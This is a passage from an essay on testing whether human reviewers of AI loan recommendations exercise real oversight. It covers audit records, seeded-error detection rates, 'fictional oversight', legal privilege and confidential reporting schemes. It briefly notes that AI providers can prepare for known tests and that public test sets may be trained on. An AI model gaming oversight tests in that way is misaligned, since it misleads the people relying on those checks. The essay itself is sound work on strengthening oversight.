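`2026-11-12 14:07:31 | case 48213 | recommendation: APPROVE | reviewer: m.keller | decision: APPROVED`

A fuller record might look like this:

| What the bank records | Entry for case 48213 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved unchanged by m.keller, 12 November 2026, 14:07:31 |
| Information shown | The AI system's one-page summary (copy stored) |
| Independent sources opened | None; payslip locked for loan officers |
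| Judgment before seeing the recommendation | None entered |
| Time | Window open for 2 min 10 s, with activity for 1 min 25 s |
| Powers | Could reject or ask for documents; bank pays out on 13 November at the earliest |
| Later corrections | None so far |

The fourth row is empty because the bank shows its recommendation straight away. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a tool that makes reviewers finish their own evaluation of a document before it shows the AI's next to theirs.

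The second part of the record describes the group that Keller belongs to:

| Test of all loan officers, October 2026, 16 cases a day each | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Caught a misread bonus, payslip accessible | 72 of 90 (80%) | 71% to 87% |
| Caught a misread bonus, payslip locked | 0 of 30 (0%) | 0% to 11% |
| Caught an existing loan missing from the applicant's debts | 24 of 40 (60%) | 45% to 74% |
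| Wrongly rejected a sound application | 12 of 600 (2%) | 1.1% to 3.5% |

The two parts are most useful together. Suppose the AI system misreads a bonus in 5% of applications, and the short log line is the same whether the payslip is accessible or locked. If the payslip is accessible, a loan officer's approval lowers the chance of a misread bonus to about 1%. If it is locked, the chance stays at about 5%, so Keller's approval is no evidence that the system read the bonus correctly.

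| Claim | Short log line | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with Keller's password approved the loan | Supports it | Supports it |
| Keller could have found a misread bonus | No evidence | Strong evidence against it |
| Loan officers catch most misread bonuses | No evidence | Supports it for accessible payslips, contradicts it for locked ones |
| Keller was paying attention | No evidence | Little evidence, since 85 seconds of activity could be reading or clicking |
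| The income figure is right | No evidence | Almost no evidence |

### Reviewable decisions and fictional oversight

Even the fuller record begins when the AI system sends Keller a case. Cobbe, Lee and Singh argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) that records should begin much earlier. They call a process *reviewable* if its records let someone assess all of it, from the decision to buy a system to later audits. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which courts generally examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether the outcome was right.

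At Keller's bank, a reviewable process would record the contract with the provider, the assessment of its risks, the choice of caseload and the decision to lock the payslips, each with its own name and date. Cobbe and colleagues also insist on recording what people actually do, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. The bank's manual may require loan officers to compare the income with the payslip, but that is no evidence that anyone does.

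Recording everything would be a mistake, because investigators could not find what they need. Cobbe and colleagues want information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use it. A court deciding who is liable for a bad loan needs the entry for that loan, while a manager planning next year's staffing needs only the caseload and the group's results.

Such records could expose what Kasneci and Kasneci, in their July 2026 paper, call *fictional human oversight*, a process that people supposedly supervise although the reviewer "lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment". They want organisations to run "explicit tests of reviewing power" instead of relying on the claim that a human is in the loop. The tests should cover the working conditions discussed earlier and whether the organisation protects reviewers who disagree. The paper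 suggests tracking review times, override rates and the detection rate for seeded errors. It also recommends setting failure thresholds at which the organisation stops using the system.

The paper is a perspective piece without new data, and Kasneci and Kasneci call their indicators illustrative. Their term also suggests a sharper division between real and fictional oversight than a test is likely to find. In the bank's October results, oversight was fictional for misread bonuses in locked payslips but fairly good for those in accessible ones, and Keller may have reviewed both kinds on the same afternoon.

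### What should follow from a low score

The bank should decide what counts as a low score before it runs the test. When organisations use human review to test an AI system, the ICO expects them to write the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance into the test plan. The bank could do the same for the reviewers. Such targets are rare. Green argues that policies on human oversight have no clear measure of success, because they ask officials both to follow rules and to use discretion.

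If loan officers run out of time, the bank can give each of them fewer cases, by hiring more people or by using the AI system for fewer loans. If they lack evidence, giving them access to it will help more. Unlocking the payslips could raise the detection rate for misread bonuses from 60% to about 80%, if loan officers read these payslips as well as they read the others. For reviewers who have time and evidence but agree with the AI too easily, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking for a written reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of their agreements.

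If the bank will not pay for any of this, it can at least claim less. It could replace "A loan officer checks every application" with "Loan officers check the income figure only where they can open the payslip." The new wording may sound embarrassing, but it would show an inspector where the errors get through.

UK law has made such honesty easier. Since 5 February 2026 it has been more permissive towards wholly automated decisions with significant effects, as long as the organisation provides safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO now says that organisations using recruitment tools can either keep human involvement meaningful and consistent or automate the decisions with the safeguards. Checking a few cases isn't enough for the first option, because the ICO's draft guidance requires meaningful involvement in every decision, according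 to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*.

Many organisations probably choose the wrong label without noticing. The ICO spoke with 30 employers and concluded that many who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, according to Keystone Law (2026). An employer that tested its reviewers might discover the mistake before the regulator did.

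Sometimes the best response is to remove the human step. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes that a reviewer without the necessary competence, information and time "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". Ghanem would let security software act alone if errors do little harm, the software can undo them quickly, an independent check exists and attackers cannot easily influence the inputs. Removing duplicate security alerts meets these conditions, but approving an €18,000 loan does not, because the bank can't easily recover money the borrower has spent. The EU's GDPR also restricts fully automated loan decisions.

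For actions in between, Ghanem proposes that people set limits in advance, keep the power to stop the system and check a sample of actions afterwards. Ghanem predicts that at high volume this would catch more errors than asking someone to approve every action, but has not tested it. The prediction is plausible for coding agents, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. But a later check can't prevent damage, so the limits have to exclude irreversible actions.

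### Low scores as evidence in court

The bank's lawyers may object to measuring detection at all. Suppose a borrower sues because the bank lent her far more than she could repay. The October results would show that the bank knew its loan officers caught no misread bonuses in locked payslips and kept lending anyway.

US law offers a partial answer for one kind of fault, discrimination in lending, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans. When a lender voluntarily tests whether it complies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules in *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* make the results *privileged*, which means that government agencies and applicants can't obtain them to prove a violation of the Act. Lenders may use fictitious applicants in these tests, and the U.S. Code's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* allows an independent third party to run them.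 If the results show that a violation probably occurred, the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes steps to correct the violation's cause and effects.

The privilege would not cover a test like the one in October. The CFPB excludes tests of employee efficiency and any other test not designed to check the lender's compliance with this law. A US lender might qualify if it planted recommendations to refuse women whose finances matched those of accepted men, then counted how many its loan officers corrected. Even then, the privilege would not apply to a lawsuit based only on state law. After finding a violation, a court may also use the results to decide the penalty.

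A lender also loses the privilege if it voluntarily publishes any part of the results or uses them to defend itself. Outsiders can learn when and how a lender ran a test, but not the results, so they are hardly better off than with a sign-off record. A law meant to encourage tests of reviewers could instead protect organisations that publish their results and fix the faults by a deadline.

Refusing to test reviewers also carries legal risk. The patients who sued Cigna had no detection rate to cite, but the reported average of 1.2 seconds per denial was damaging without one. A bank that found its reviewers scored poorly in October and gave them access to the payslips in November may look better in court than a bank that never tested them.

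### Staff monitoring and protected reporting

Loan officers also have reason to resist the fuller record, because it shows which files Keller opened and how long Keller was inactive. A manager could use it to discipline people for slow afternoons. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records create privacy risks, and they recommend controlling access to the records and logging who uses them.

The bank could also report detection rates only for the whole team. This would lose little information in the short run, because one person's monthly score is mostly luck. But a team can have a good average even if one reviewer approves everything without reading it, so someone outside the management line should be able to look at individual results once there are enough of them.

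Kasneci and Kasneci also want reviewers to report near misses, such as an error someone caught just before the money went out. A planted error shows that loan officers missed something, but in a report they can also give the reason, such as a caseload that had doubled that week. People are unlikely to write reports that their managers can use as evidence against them.

US aviation has had a system for this problem since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics to report hazards and mistakes, but it can also punish them. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the reports therefore go to NASA. NASA deletes identifying details and returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern crimes or accidents.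 The FAA says that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

People who report also get some protection if the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA may still record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the person reported it within ten days, did not commit it deliberately and has had no other violation in five years. This protection does not cover violations that involve a crime or accident or reveal a lack of competence. NASA warns people not to report accidents or crimes through the programme, because it forwards those reports with the names attached.

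A university or industry association could play NASA's role for people who review AI output, but it would have to change some of the terms. The FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations, which would rule out a loan officer who knowingly approves twenty applications unread to clear a queue, and the bank badly needs that report. Removing names would also do little to hide who filed a report at a lender with three loan officers, so the association would have to combine reports from several small firms before sharing them. Even a good reporting system would not replace the tests, because reviewers can't report errors they didn't notice.

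### Easy tests and small budgets

A bank that has to publish its detection rates has a reason to plant errors that are easy to catch. For example, it could change a €3,000 bonus to €300,000, which nearly every loan officer would notice. Reviewers and AI providers can also prepare for a test if they know its contents, so Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and changing them regularly.

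As at AI companies, outsiders should choose some of the errors, perhaps from a shared library. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, gave the papers to AI reviewers and published the whole set. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A bank writing its own test might easily forget to include omissions, because people tend to think of errors as wrong figures.

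Litvak did not count false alarms. The set is public, so developers may train later AI systems on it, and human reviewers can look up the answers. A shared library for lenders should therefore publish the types of error with a few examples and keep most of the cases secret.

Such a library would also help small lenders, who can't afford to write their own cases. Suppose ten of them each plant 12 errors a year, and their staff catch 72 of the 120. Together they can report a detection rate of 60%, with a confidence interval from 51% to 68%. A single lender whose staff catch seven of 12 has an interval from 32% to 81%, which is too wide to be much use. But a lender whose staff can't open any payslips could go unnoticed in the combined figure.

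Small lenders should probably start with the fuller record of each decision, because the provider can build it once for all customers. Testing may also become cheaper. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that participants in a 2025 research seminar planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable. One group there also proposed comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight, which would show a lender whether its reviews improve decisions.

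### Who should hold the results

Each organisation that might hold the results has a use for them and a reason to misuse or avoid them:

| Holder | What it can do with the results | Risk if nobody else has them |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the bank) | Change caseloads and access to documents | It ignores a low score |
| Provider | Fix the errors that reviewers miss most often | It plays down faults in a product it sells |
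| Auditor | Check the test and compare clients | It depends on the bank for its fee |
| Regulator | Compare lenders and order changes | Banks avoid testing for fear of penalties |

Dividing the results is probably better than giving them all to one party. The bank could keep the individual records and tell the provider which types of error loan officers miss, without naming anyone. The auditor could see everything and choose some of the planted errors. The regulator could receive the group's detection and false-alarm rates, the test date and a note on what the bank did next.

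Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on the results. Yorke's *Beyond Accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment of an AI system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. For the bank, the trigger might be a detection rate below 50% for any serious type of error. The person who scrutinises the result should not be the manager whose budget would pay for the remedy.

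These records would change who gets the blame for case 48213. Suppose the borrower stops repaying and an investigator looks up the loan. The record still names Keller, but it also shows that the payslip was locked. The October results show that loan officers caught none of the 30 planted errors of this kind. Another entry shows that a manager received those results on 3 November, nine days before Keller approved the loan, and left the payslips locked. Most of the blame then seems to belong to the manager.

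The same records could also count against Keller. If the payslip had been accessible and Keller had not opened it, it would be hard to blame the working conditions, because colleagues with the same caseload catch 80% of errors like this one. But if Keller had read the payslip and still missed the bonus, there would be a reason for leniency, since the group misses one such error in five.

The manager may have had no power to unlock the payslips either. If so, the manager was also in a moral crumple zone, one level above Keller. The bank should also record what the manager asked for and who refused it.
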